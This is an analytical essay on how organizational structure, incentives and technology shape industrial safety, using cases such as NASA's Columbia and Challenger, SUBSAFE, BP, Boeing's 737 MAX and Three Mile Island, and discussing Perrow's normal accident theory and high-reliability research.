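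Practice near the limit might have helped the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, who had been slow to recognize a kick, an unplanned flow of fluid into the well. The ferry at Zeebrugge needed something much simpler, lights on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were closed. Captains had asked for these lights, and the company had refused.

A visible limit also lets managers make patients safer by adding resources when they are needed, without requiring anyone to care more about patients. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that 1 per cent more capacity at the hospitals they studied would save about 22 lives a year and cost €30.4 million if it were fully staffed all the time. Bringing in the extra staff only on days above the threshold would save as many lives for 43 per cent less. Sharing capacity between nearby hospitals would prevent about a third of the deaths caused by crowding.

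Showing people a limit may encourage them to work right up to it. Rasmussen accepts this risk because he thinks a known limit can be safer than a wide margin that shrinks unnoticed. That seems reasonable when engineers can locate the limit precisely. But the German threshold could lie anywhere from 88.9 to 96.0 per cent, so a hospital that plans to run at 92 per cent may already be past it.

Knowing about a danger also doesn't help people who lack the power to act on it. The workers at Texas City who feared an explosion could not shut down a unit for repairs or restore its budget. Rasmussen separates having information from being committed to act on it, and asks whether managers will pay to maintain the defences. Under cost pressure they may not, unless someone whose own targets don't depend on output has the authority to insist.

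## Who safety specialists report to

Most organizations that do hazardous work employ people whose job is to object to danger. Whether they can insist on their objections depends a good deal on who pays and promotes them. A safety engineer who relies on a project manager for budget, promotion and information will tend to see risks as the manager does, even if both are honest.

### How dependence changes a judgment

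Suppose a safety engineer has to approve or refuse a rocket launch. Refusing means a delay that costs $10 million but removes the danger, and an accident would do $4 billion of harm. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of an accident is above 0.25 per cent ($10 million ÷ $4 billion).

The engineer faces different stakes. The project manager decides whether to keep the engineer on, so the engineer would lose 2 points in career prospects by refusing to approve a launch. Approving a launch that ends in disaster would mean losing 100 points through guilt and disgrace. An engineer who weighed only these stakes would refuse only when the chance of an accident was above 2 per cent, and so would approve launches up to eight times as risky as the organization should accept.

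If refusing a launch can't hurt an engineer's career, the engineer has a reason to refuse every launch, however small the risk. An independent specialist therefore needs limits too, such as published standards to apply and a senior official who can hear an appeal.

Few people make such calculations consciously. More often the evidence is ambiguous, and reading it as reassuring is more comfortable than arguing with a manager they see every day. If the project team also controls the test results, the engineer can't estimate the risk independently and can only endorse the team's estimate.

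### Six powers

A technical authority is a person or office that sets safety standards and approves exceptions independently of the people responsible for schedule and cost. Six powers make it independent in practice.

| Power | What a project manager can do if the authority lacks it |
|---|---|
| Setting standards | Write requirements that the project already meets |
| Approving waivers, which are permissions to depart from a standard | Keep the standard but excuse the project from it |
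| Its own funding | Buy less safety analysis when money is short |
| Its own appointments and promotions | Replace or pass over people who object |
| Access to data | Decline to collect or share the evidence for an objection |
| Power to stop work | Listen to the objection and carry on |

These powers depend on each other. An office with its own budget but no say over waivers can only write reports. If an office approves waivers without seeing the data, it has little choice but to trust the applicant.

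### The loss of *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing's heat shield. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

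NASA's shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs, safety, technical requirements and waivers. It bought safety services from the agency's field centres, so the amount of checking depended on what it was willing to pay for. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at different points in the safety process. That official was expected to give an independent assessment of work they were responsible for.

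The programme's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew. Waivers covered 3,233 of them, about 77 per cent, and more than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA granted a waiver when it couldn't redesign or replace a component, and a machine as complex as the shuttle might never have flown without some. But the managers who needed the shuttle to fly were also deciding which dangers to accept. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

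NASA was also in a hurry to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that shuttle employees received a screensaver that counted down to the launch. They think the screensaver showed staff that the construction schedule came first, whatever managers said about safety.

Two shuttle flights before *Columbia*'s last, foam struck one of the booster rockets. Managers accepted a thin argument that the problem was not dangerous and launched the next shuttle. After foam hit *Columbia*, the head of the team managing the flight looked up that argument and called it "lousy" in an email.

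Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that an organization that takes danger seriously asks people to prove that an operation is safe. The engineers relied instead on a computer model designed for debris 400 times smaller than the foam that had hit the wing. Their findings took 40 minutes to present to one group, but the managers in charge heard about them in a three-minute item. The safety staff at these meetings were largely silent.

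The Board recommended a technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would set technical standards, grant all waivers to them, analyse hazards across the whole shuttle and verify that each launch was ready. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly.

That last power might have mattered most. Managers could not have classified the earlier foam strike as a minor problem on their own, and an authority investigating that strike would have had a reason to demand pictures of *Columbia*. But foam had been falling off shuttles for two decades, and people throughout the programme had got used to it. A separate budget would not have made safety staff curious about something they also thought harmless. The Board itself wrote that culture can persist through reorganizations, so moving a reporting line may not be enough.

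NASA had received much the same advice before. After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters but didn't give it that authority. In 1990 congressional auditors found that safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 2002 another task force suggested that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that NASA's safety programme had kept its name but lost most of its important functions. An agency can therefore reorganize its safety staff on paper without much changing who controls their funding.

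### The submarine programme

The Board took its model partly from the US Navy. The submarine USS *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme covering the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface after flooding. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive until independent staff had recertified it.

SUBSAFE separates the manager who has to deliver a submarine from the people who decide whether it is safe. A manager who wants an exception needs approval from two other organizations, one that owns the technical requirements and another that verifies compliance. The Board found that the Navy granted few exceptions and that the programme was relatively immune to budget pressure.

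Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. (USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, had not been certified.) The record is impressive, but most of the 16 losses happened before the end of the Second World War, so the rate was already falling. SUBSAFE also brought better designs, training and record-keeping, in addition to the separate approvals.

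The programme's weak point has been access to data. For about three decades, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarines. The Navy's technical staff relied on the foundry for information, even though their pay didn't depend on it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no responsibility for schedule or cost. The rockets it checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. This comparison is limited because the two groups may have differed in their rockets and budgets. The Board also chose its examples from organizations with good records, so they can't show how often an independent authority fails.

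### NASA's first version

NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority. The chief engineer delegated power to individual experts, called warrant holders, for particular systems or engineering disciplines. Headquarters paid for their work from a common pool, and they had the same authority as a programme manager on questions of human safety. SpaceRef reported that an outside task group judged that this met the Board's intent because it took technical requirements out of the shuttle programme's direct control.

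In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005), Dulac, Leveson and colleagues at MIT then examined how the arrangement might fail. They built a computer simulation of NASA from nine linked models that covered topics such as launch rates, safety budgets, staff skills and the authority itself. In a system dynamics model, quantities feed back on each other over time. For example, successful launches raise expectations, which raise schedule pressure, which can reduce the attention people pay to safety.

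The researchers ran the simulation 200 times, varying the assumptions about the technical authority by up to 30 per cent in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority quickly became effective and kept risk low for a long time. Its effectiveness then declined slowly, because people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work. In one typical run, a serious accident or incident occurred after about 71 years, when the equipment was very old.

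In the other runs, the authority's influence rose briefly and then collapsed. The authority started with some combination of too little money, too few staff and too little support, so it could not have a lasting effect. As it lost influence, it struggled to attract good engineers, and its decisions got worse. Managers eventually spent more on safety because of accidents, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use the money well. Its overworked staff began to issue many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

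A rising number of waivers was a poor warning sign in the simulation, because it appeared only once risk was already climbing. The number of problems under investigation was an earlier sign. Dulac and colleagues also suggest watching whether the authority can still recruit the best engineers, since employees usually know which jobs are prestigious.

The researchers found another weakness in the design. Warrant holders had independent funding, but the engineers who supplied them with analysis also worked for the projects under review. Too many investigations could overwhelm these engineers, who would then cut corners and fall further behind. The researchers concluded that distributing technical decisions more widely might help.

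Nobody knows whether 30 per cent is the right range for the assumptions, so the fact that 75 per cent of runs succeeded doesn't mean there is a 75 per cent chance of success. In an earlier version of the simulation, the authority greatly reduced risk, but that result was largely built in, because the simulation represented the authority as better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety staff. The account of how an authority decays is more useful than the numbers, and readers can check it against what happens at a real organization.

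### The version NASA kept

The original arrangement lasted only about a year before a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced it. He moved technical authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres and to the chief engineers assigned to individual projects. People who knew the work would hold the authority, but their chain of command would still be separate from the project manager's until the two met at the top of the agency.

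NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe the later rules and list three authorities, for engineering, safety and health. A project's engineering authority is funded from outside the project, and managers in the centre's engineering organization sign its performance reviews. The engineering authority also sits on the project's decision boards, which gives it access to information.

Suppose NASA requires a tank to withstand 1.5 times its normal pressure, and a project chooses a factor of 2. The project can later go back to 1.5 without a waiver because it chose the extra margin itself. Going down to 1.4 requires a waiver from the technical authority. If the authority says no, the project can accept the decision, appeal to a higher level or withdraw the request.

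The authority is weaker on other matters. A project manager can generally go ahead "at risk" while senior officials consider an objection, but has to tell them first. The project still pays the engineers who do most of the detailed analysis, so NASA kept the weakness the MIT researchers had identified.

Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station in 2024 but had serious thruster trouble on the way. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, reclassified the flight as a "Type A mishap", the agency's most serious category. According to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026), Isaacman said NASA should have done so from the start and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights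 on schedule. Scientific American reported that decision-making and leadership troubled him more than the hardware did.

More than twenty years after *Columbia*, pressure from a programme apparently still influenced how NASA classified a dangerous event. NASA deserves credit for deciding to bring the astronauts home on another craft, though it is hard to say how much of that credit belongs to the technical authority.

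The conditions under which the simulated authority collapsed are also becoming more relevant. NASA's outside safety panel wants technical authority to have adequate resources, steady support from leaders, consistent standards and independence from cost and schedule, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. But budget cuts are shrinking NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports. The panel also worries that contracts to buy services from companies blur who is accountable for safety.

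### BP and ExxonMobil

Oil companies have made opposite choices about where to put their safety specialists. From the 1990s, BP operated as a federation of business units, whose heads had wide freedom as long as they met their performance targets. Head office could advise them on safety but had limited control over how they ran their plants. Hopkins argues that decentralized structures let profit and production take precedence over safety, and that companies do better with centralized control of risk.

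After its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and caused a huge oil spill, Exxon adopted a single safety management system for the whole company, and local managers could not choose their own standards. In 2006 ExxonMobil abandoned Blackbeard, a very deep well in the Gulf of Mexico, because it was concerned about the pressure, although it had spent more than $100 million there. Another company later drilled the same well deeper without a blowout. ExxonMobil was evidently willing to give up a lot of money for safety, but nobody can tell whether it avoided a disaster.

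ExxonMobil has had serious accidents despite its centralized standards. In 2015 an explosion at its refinery in Torrance, California, threw debris close to tanks containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had relied on an old permission to depart from normal procedure without properly checking that it suited the new situation. Failing to recheck such permissions is dangerous under either structure.

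After Deepwater Horizon, BP moved toward the ExxonMobil model. Bob Dudley created a central safety and operational risk function whose head reported to the chief executive. The function set common standards and audited compliance, and its staff worked inside the business units with authority to intervene in technical work. This gave specialists local knowledge and a separate reporting line to the chief executive.

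The head of BP's safety function was on the senior executive team until 2020, when Dudley's successor as chief executive, Bernard Looney, reorganized the company. No one on Looney's leadership team was responsible for safety alone. Safety specialists at lower levels may have kept their powers, but a dispute between safety and production could now reach Looney through someone who was also responsible for production.

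These histories fit the case for central control but don't prove it. The two companies also differed in their leaders, assets and the age of their refineries, and BP grew quickly by buying competitors that already had problems.

### Boeing's certification engineers

American law lets aircraft manufacturers do some of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design better. For these reasons, Boeing employees have long examined Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf.

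The FAA used to appoint the Boeing engineers who had authority to approve designs for the government, and they dealt directly with the FAA. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the engineers kept that authority, but the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In 2020 the transportation committee of the House of Representatives found that Boeing employees had discussed playing down MCAS as early as 2013, because describing it as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the engineers representing the FAA agreed with the plan.

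The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of these engineers said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about consequences if they reported it. The survey can't show how often pressure changed a decision. FAA officials also made mistakes unrelated to who paid Boeing's engineers. Still, the engineer's agreement to play down MCAS is close to what the theory predicts, because it saved the company money and left the regulator with less information.

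Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the engineers manufacturers choose and by prohibiting managers from interfering with them. Boeing also changed who the engineers reported to, but in 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that managers, though they had fewer opportunities for retaliation than before, could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

### When the people closest to the work should decide

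High-reliability organizations are said to run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Researchers who study them often favour letting the people closest to the work make decisions. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing. A sailor who sees an obstruction on the deck has no time to consult a distant safety office.

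In their 2011 paper, Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor can stop a landing but can't authorize one that others consider unsafe. The rules for stopping are fairly simple, and an unnecessary stop usually wastes little more than fuel and time. They think local decisions are much riskier when their effects combine with those of decisions made elsewhere, as happened with the ferry at Zeebrugge.

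A separate office can also lose touch with the work. In 1992, Exxon's Australian subsidiary, Esso, moved its engineers from the Longford gas plant to Melbourne, some 200 kilometres away. An explosion at the plant killed two workers in 1998, and a royal commission found that the move had deprived operators of knowledge they used to get from the engineers. Esso was using Exxon's central safety system at the time, which specified what should happen at the plant, but the people who understood the hazards no longer worked there.

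The two arguments suit different decisions. Anyone who sees an immediate danger should be able to stop work, because delay can be fatal and a false alarm usually does little harm. Waivers should go to an independent authority, because there is normally time to consider them and because a project that saves money by breaking a standard may be shifting the risk to someone else. An authority that sees every waiver can also notice when individually reasonable exceptions are piling up, which someone working on a single component can't.

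Investigating a strange result is harder to assign, because it requires detailed knowledge of the equipment and freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion. It may be best for specialists to work inside the project while someone outside it controls their pay and promotion. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme reduces the risk of isolation differently, by regularly rotating key headquarters staff into field jobs. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to see the results of many of the exceptions the programme has allowed.

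## What normal accident theory says about cultural remedies

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some technologies the worst accidents come from combinations of small faults that nobody could have noticed beforehand. If he is right, these accidents will sometimes happen even where everyone cares about safety. New bonuses or reporting lines may not prevent them either, since even an independent specialist can refuse a waiver only if somebody has noticed the danger.

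Perrow usually explained organizations by asking who held power in them. In 1979 he agreed to write a paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Perrow (2012) recalls in *Getting to Catastrophe* that he quickly decided "something other than power was at work".

### Complexity and coupling

The theory that grew out of that paper appears in Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999; first edition 1984). It depends on two properties of a technology: interactive complexity and tight coupling.

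Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan or operators cannot see. Perrow gives the example of a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil followed a path nobody had intended, seeping into the pump room and then past the packing around a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

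Tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. The steps of a tightly coupled process can't be delayed and must happen in a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. In a chemical plant, for example, a tank between two units might hold six hours' supply for the second, so a four-hour breakdown in the first wouldn't affect it. If managers saved money by installing a tank that held one hour's supply, the same breakdown would stop both units.

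A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads. Operators of a dam can usually tell what is wrong because the system is fairly simple, even though it is tightly coupled. When a technology is both complex and tightly coupled, operators don't have enough time to work out what is happening. Perrow calls the result a normal accident, or system accident. By "normal" he means that such accidents are inevitable, not that they are frequent.

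Testing can't find every dangerous combination of faults because there are too many to try. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of faults and about 3.9 million possible sets of four. Testing every set of four, at one a minute, day and night, would take more than seven years. Nearly all the sets would be harmless, but nobody would know in advance which ones to skip.

### Four faults in thirteen seconds

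A university course's review of *Normal Accidents* describes four faults in the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. It probably began when about a cup of water leaked from a seal and caused a false signal that stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but a maintenance crew had left those pumps' valves closed two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators, who took eight minutes to discover the problem.

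The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept producing heat. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam and water, then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, all in the first 13 seconds.

The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and the reactor lost a third of its cooling water. Other pumps were forcing in more water, but the operators reduced the flow because they were following procedures against letting a tank called the pressurizer fill up. Part of the core melted. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded 33 hours after the accident began, producing about half the pressure the building could withstand.

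*High reliability organizations* quotes Perrow as writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." The operators weren't careless, but by guarding against a danger they knew about, they worsened one they were unaware of.

### Safety devices that cause accidents

Engineers often respond to a failure by adding a backup or another protective device. Perrow objects that each addition creates new ways for parts to interact. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues note that the zirconium was there as an extra safety feature.

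The American military's missile warning headquarters in Colorado continually sent its command posts a test message to confirm that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent computer chip failed and began replacing the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that no attack was under way.

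Backups also protect less than they seem to when one cause can disable them all. Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, and each fails 1 in 100 times it is needed. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that 1 time in 1,000 a crew has left both pumps' valves closed, as at Three Mile Island. The chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000 (10 from closed valves and 1 from unrelated failures), which is 11 times as high.

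A third pump behind the same valves would reduce the risk only to about 0.001. If its wiring and pipes created a 1 in 5,000 chance of a new accident, the total risk would rise to 0.0012, and the plant would be safer without the third pump.

Backups can also lead people to take more risks. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second rubber seal behind the first in each joint of its booster rockets. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) reports that managers were more willing to launch in cold weather because they thought the second seal would hold if the first failed. But the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

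### Vigilance and power

A campaign for vigilance is meant to get people to watch for signs of danger, which is difficult if they don't know what the signs mean. Operators facing strange readings have to guess at an explanation. If the next few readings fit, they tend to forget that it was a guess, and later readings that contradict it seem mysterious. Perrow accepts that training and quality control reduce the number of system accidents. But "better training alone will not solve the problem", he writes in a passage quoted by CAIDA, an internet research group.

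Perrow's other objection concerns the people who choose the technology and set its pace. In 1967 the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours, after BP's agent warned that missing high water at the port would mean a five-day wait. He met fishing boats, turned too late at full speed and hit the rocks, spilling some 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow points out that the hurry reduced slack, so cost pressure can make a loosely coupled operation more tightly coupled.

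The *Challenger* accident shows most clearly how explanations based on culture differ from those based on power. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it was too cold to fly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later attributed the decision to launch largely to people at NASA having come to treat damage to the seals as normal. Perrow wrote that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power." He thought Vaughan's explanation played down what happened that night, when managers told the engineers to take off their engineering hats and put on their managerial ones.

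Perrow is surely right that authority settled the argument that evening. But unless the managers were knowingly gambling with the crew's lives, they must have believed the risk was acceptable, and habit may explain why.

### What talk of culture leaves out

Silbey develops the point about power by sorting writing on safety culture into three conceptions:

- Culture as an attitude that causes behaviour. Researchers measure it with surveys, and managers try to improve it.
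- Culture as something leaders can engineer by organizing work well, with backups, training and local authority to act.
- Culture as something that emerges from everyday practice and conflict, so that nobody can reliably steer it.

Silbey favours the last and argues that the other two treat an organization as if its members all wanted the same thing. Everyone benefits from fewer explosions, but not equally. A manager may earn a bonus for keeping a unit running, while the operator who stands next to it risks being hurt if it explodes. Silbey found hardly any mention of power, conflict or inequality in the literature promoting safety culture.

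Accident explanations that leave out incentives and organizational design tend to shift blame to lower-level workers. After the Texas City explosion, BP listed tired workers among the root causes. The independent panel led by James Baker instead pointed to managers who had relied on routine overtime rather than hiring more people.

At least one of Silbey's examples is less convincing. After a train crash at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people in 1988, a judge called for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime. Silbey reads these recommendations as aimed at workers rather than management, but only managers can decide to hire more people and cut overtime.

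Leo Tasca, a student of Perrow's, provides better evidence that interests influence explanations. He compared official reports on four ship collisions with the evidence in the lawsuits that followed. In all four, the official finding neglected or ignored the factors that would have made the shipowners liable, and the owners then lost in court. The sample is small and limited to expensive collisions that led to lawsuits, but the errors all favoured the shipowners.

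Silbey proposes strengthening groups that can resist managers, such as unions, regulators and people who sue. This would also be a structural change, though a company can't be expected to make it voluntarily.

### The structure of the machine

The structure in Perrow's theory is mainly that of the technology, meaning how the parts of a plant connect, rather than pay or reporting lines. His work therefore supports the claim that culture follows structure less than it may seem to. If the owner of Three Mile Island had paid its operators a bonus for safety, or put an independent safety officer in the control room, the light would still have misled them.

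Perrow also doubts that any distribution of authority suits a technology that is both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires staff to follow orders or written procedures immediately, but complexity means people on the spot must be free to ignore the manual when it doesn't fit. He and his colleagues "could not find a way to have both".

His remedies are therefore changes to the technology. Designers can divide it into modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. If the 100 parts in the earlier example formed ten modules of ten that couldn't affect each other, every dangerous set of four would lie within a single module. That would leave 2,100 sets to test instead of 3.9 million, which would take 35 hours at one a minute. Real modules have to exchange something, so the actual reduction is smaller. Bigger buffers and slower operation also loosen coupling, and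 releasing an AI model in stages follows the same idea.

Dulac and colleagues add measures that don't require anyone to predict the accident. An engineer can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or fit plugs of different shapes so nobody can connect the wrong wires. Similarly, a ship needs lifeboats even though its designers can't list every way it might sink.

Perrow would abandon technologies that could cause a catastrophe and can't be made modular, including existing nuclear power plants. Perrow (2011), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called such systems "just too dangerous to exist". But whatever replaces a nuclear plant may also kill people, for example through air pollution from coal.

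All this limits what bonuses and reporting lines can do in a control room, but they may matter a great deal when the plant is being designed. Companies build tightly coupled plants because these are often more efficient, and Perrow traces the problem to designs that emphasized efficiency and speed. An engineering manager whose pay depends on cost has a reason to leave out the buffer tank or the sensor that shows a valve's real position. An independent technical authority could require both. Budget decisions can also make a plant more complex over time. One study that Perrow cites found that the largest and most complex refineries in its sample were also the oldest, with 70 years of additions and modifications that nobody working there could fully remember.

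### Accidents that executives cause

Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe and the system fails anyway, and he does not think that most disasters fit this description. In his 2012 essay he blames Chernobyl, Bhopal, the *Exxon Valdez* and BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico on management failures, "aided by complexity and coupling but not caused by it". His chapter *The Enduring Sources of Failure* also distinguishes executive failure from organizational and regulatory failure.

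He also attributes regulators' failures to interests. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* notes that complexity and coupling play only an incidental part in his account of these failures. The main factor is whether the industry can influence the officials who are supposed to control it.

Perrow's theory applies only to accidents that would still happen if every executive behaved well, so it is compatible with the evidence from BP about bonuses and budgets. When executives ignore warnings to save money, changing their incentives is a sensible remedy.

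That number is hard to determine because the classification of a disaster can change. In his 2011 article, Perrow presented Fukushima, where a tsunami had led to reactor meltdowns that March, as the kind of unpredictable disaster that normal accidents produce. A year later the plant's owner admitted that it had ignored tsunami warnings, and Perrow reclassified Fukushima as a management failure.

### Organizations that seem to avoid accidents

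In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley began studying organizations that had far fewer accidents than they expected from Perrow's book. They spent time with air traffic controllers, an electricity company and the crews of two aircraft carriers. In these high-reliability organizations they found leaders who put safety first, constant training, backups, and junior staff with authority to act. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such findings into advice for managers, such as paying attention to weak signals and deferring to expertise.

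Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, stresses how little the original group claimed. The researchers chose organizations they already believed to be reliable, did not set out to test a large sample, and declined to make recommendations. Like the examples the *Columbia* investigators chose, these cases can't show that the organizations' practices produced their good records.

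Bourrier's fieldwork at nuclear plants gives some support to the structural view. Workers often departed from official procedures at some plants and seldom did at others, which Bourrier attributes to how the plants had organized the work.

The definition of high reliability is generous. Roberts proposed counting an organization as highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and didn't. An airline with 100 flights a day could crash once a year and still qualify, because it would complete about 36,500 flights safely.

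### Sagan's search through the nuclear records

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Nuclear weapons were a hard case for Perrow's theory, since no American weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sagan used freedom-of-information requests to find out how close the military had come.

Silbey recounts several of the findings. Safety rules required at least two people to agree before anyone could set off a nuclear weapon, but during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 some planes took off with a single pilot who could set one off alone. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four went off and scattered radioactive debris. The bomber was in the air because a redundancy policy kept some planes flying in case an attack destroyed the missiles.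 Planners had imagined at least ten ways a shared failure might lead to a detonation, but none matched what happened.

Sagan also found that officers learned little from one incident to the next. Rival services hid embarrassing information, and people feared publicity. These failures are strong evidence that strict discipline and a shared mission are not enough to make an organization learn. Perrow welcomed the findings and said he should have paid more attention to how groups inside an organization pursue their own interests.

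But there was no nuclear explosion, and Leveson and colleagues observe that the same records could be evidence either that the military was lucky or that its defences worked well. Engineers had designed the bombs to prevent a nuclear explosion in a crash, and at Thule, at least, that defence worked.

### What survives

Leveson and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic and the Berkeley group too optimistic. They argue that the Berkeley cases were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how the sectors affect each other and keeps planes far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather and has few goals that conflict with safety. The good records of these organizations therefore support Perrow's remedy of loosening the coupling.

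Leveson and colleagues criticize Perrow for classifying whole industries, though engineers can build very different plants for the same purpose. His chart puts aircraft in the most dangerous group, but airliners rarely crash. Perrow conceded that he may have judged some technologies complex partly because he knew they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. His chart does list chemical plants separately from manufacturing, next to nuclear power, so Leveson and colleagues are unfair when they object that he rated manufacturing as safe although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents.

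A figure in Perrow's own book suggests that accident rates depend on much besides technology. In the 1990s the accident rate for air travel in Africa was 26 times the American rate. African airlines often had older planes and worse airports, but they flew the same basic kind of aircraft.

Hopkins argued in a 2001 article that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, because management failures explained it, especially failures to pass on information. A warning had come in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators also cut the flow of emergency water in that incident, but they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to alert other plants, but no alert reached Three Mile Island.

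This is strong evidence that someone could have foreseen the most important part of the accident. It doesn't show that someone could foresee every such accident, and warnings, like signs of drift, are easier to find in hindsight. Neither side has a good way to tell beforehand whether an accident is foreseeable, so Perrow's claim that some accidents are unavoidable is nearly untestable. His advice to simplify and decouple doesn't depend on that claim, because it is good even if only some dangerous combinations escape notice.

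Sharing information can also turn an unforeseeable combination into a known one. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a confusing chart and instructions from air traffic control. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about the hazard through an internal reporting programme, but TWA had no such programme. The FAA had tried to set up a national one in the late 1960s, but pilots and controllers wouldn't support it. After the crash the FAA tried again, with NASA supervising the programme and people who reported given immunity in all but extreme cases. The new programme received more than 4,000 reports a year. Perrow wanted similar programmes for nuclear power and shipping.

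## Whether culture has force of its own

Immunity probably did a lot to persuade pilots and controllers to use the FAA's reporting programme. But two crews with the same immunity may still differ in how readily they admit mistakes. Either culture causes some of that difference, or culture merely reflects a structural influence that nobody measured.

Two experiments would help settle whether culture has force of its own. In one, researchers would hold pay, rules and penalties fixed, vary people's shared norms and see whether conduct changed. In the other, they would hold the norms fixed and change the structure. Nobody can do either cleanly at a refinery, so some of the best evidence comes from outside industrial safety, from places such as parking spaces and day-care centres.

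### Climate surveys and injuries

Most research on the question compares workers' answers to safety climate surveys with injuries. He et al. (2019) cite several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, as evidence that climate is a robust predictor of safety outcomes. One of them, *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), found that a work group's climate was more strongly associated with accidents and injuries than the other factors it examined.

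A third factor could produce this association even if climate had no effect, a problem known as confounding. Suppose well-funded sites have 2 injuries per 100 workers and underfunded sites have 6, regardless of climate. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the well-funded sites have a good climate, but only 20 per cent of the underfunded ones do. If the two groups are equal in number, sites with a good climate will average 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 injuries per 100 workers, and sites with a poor climate 5.2. In a survey, injuries would appear nearly twice as common where the climate was poor, although funding explained the whole difference.

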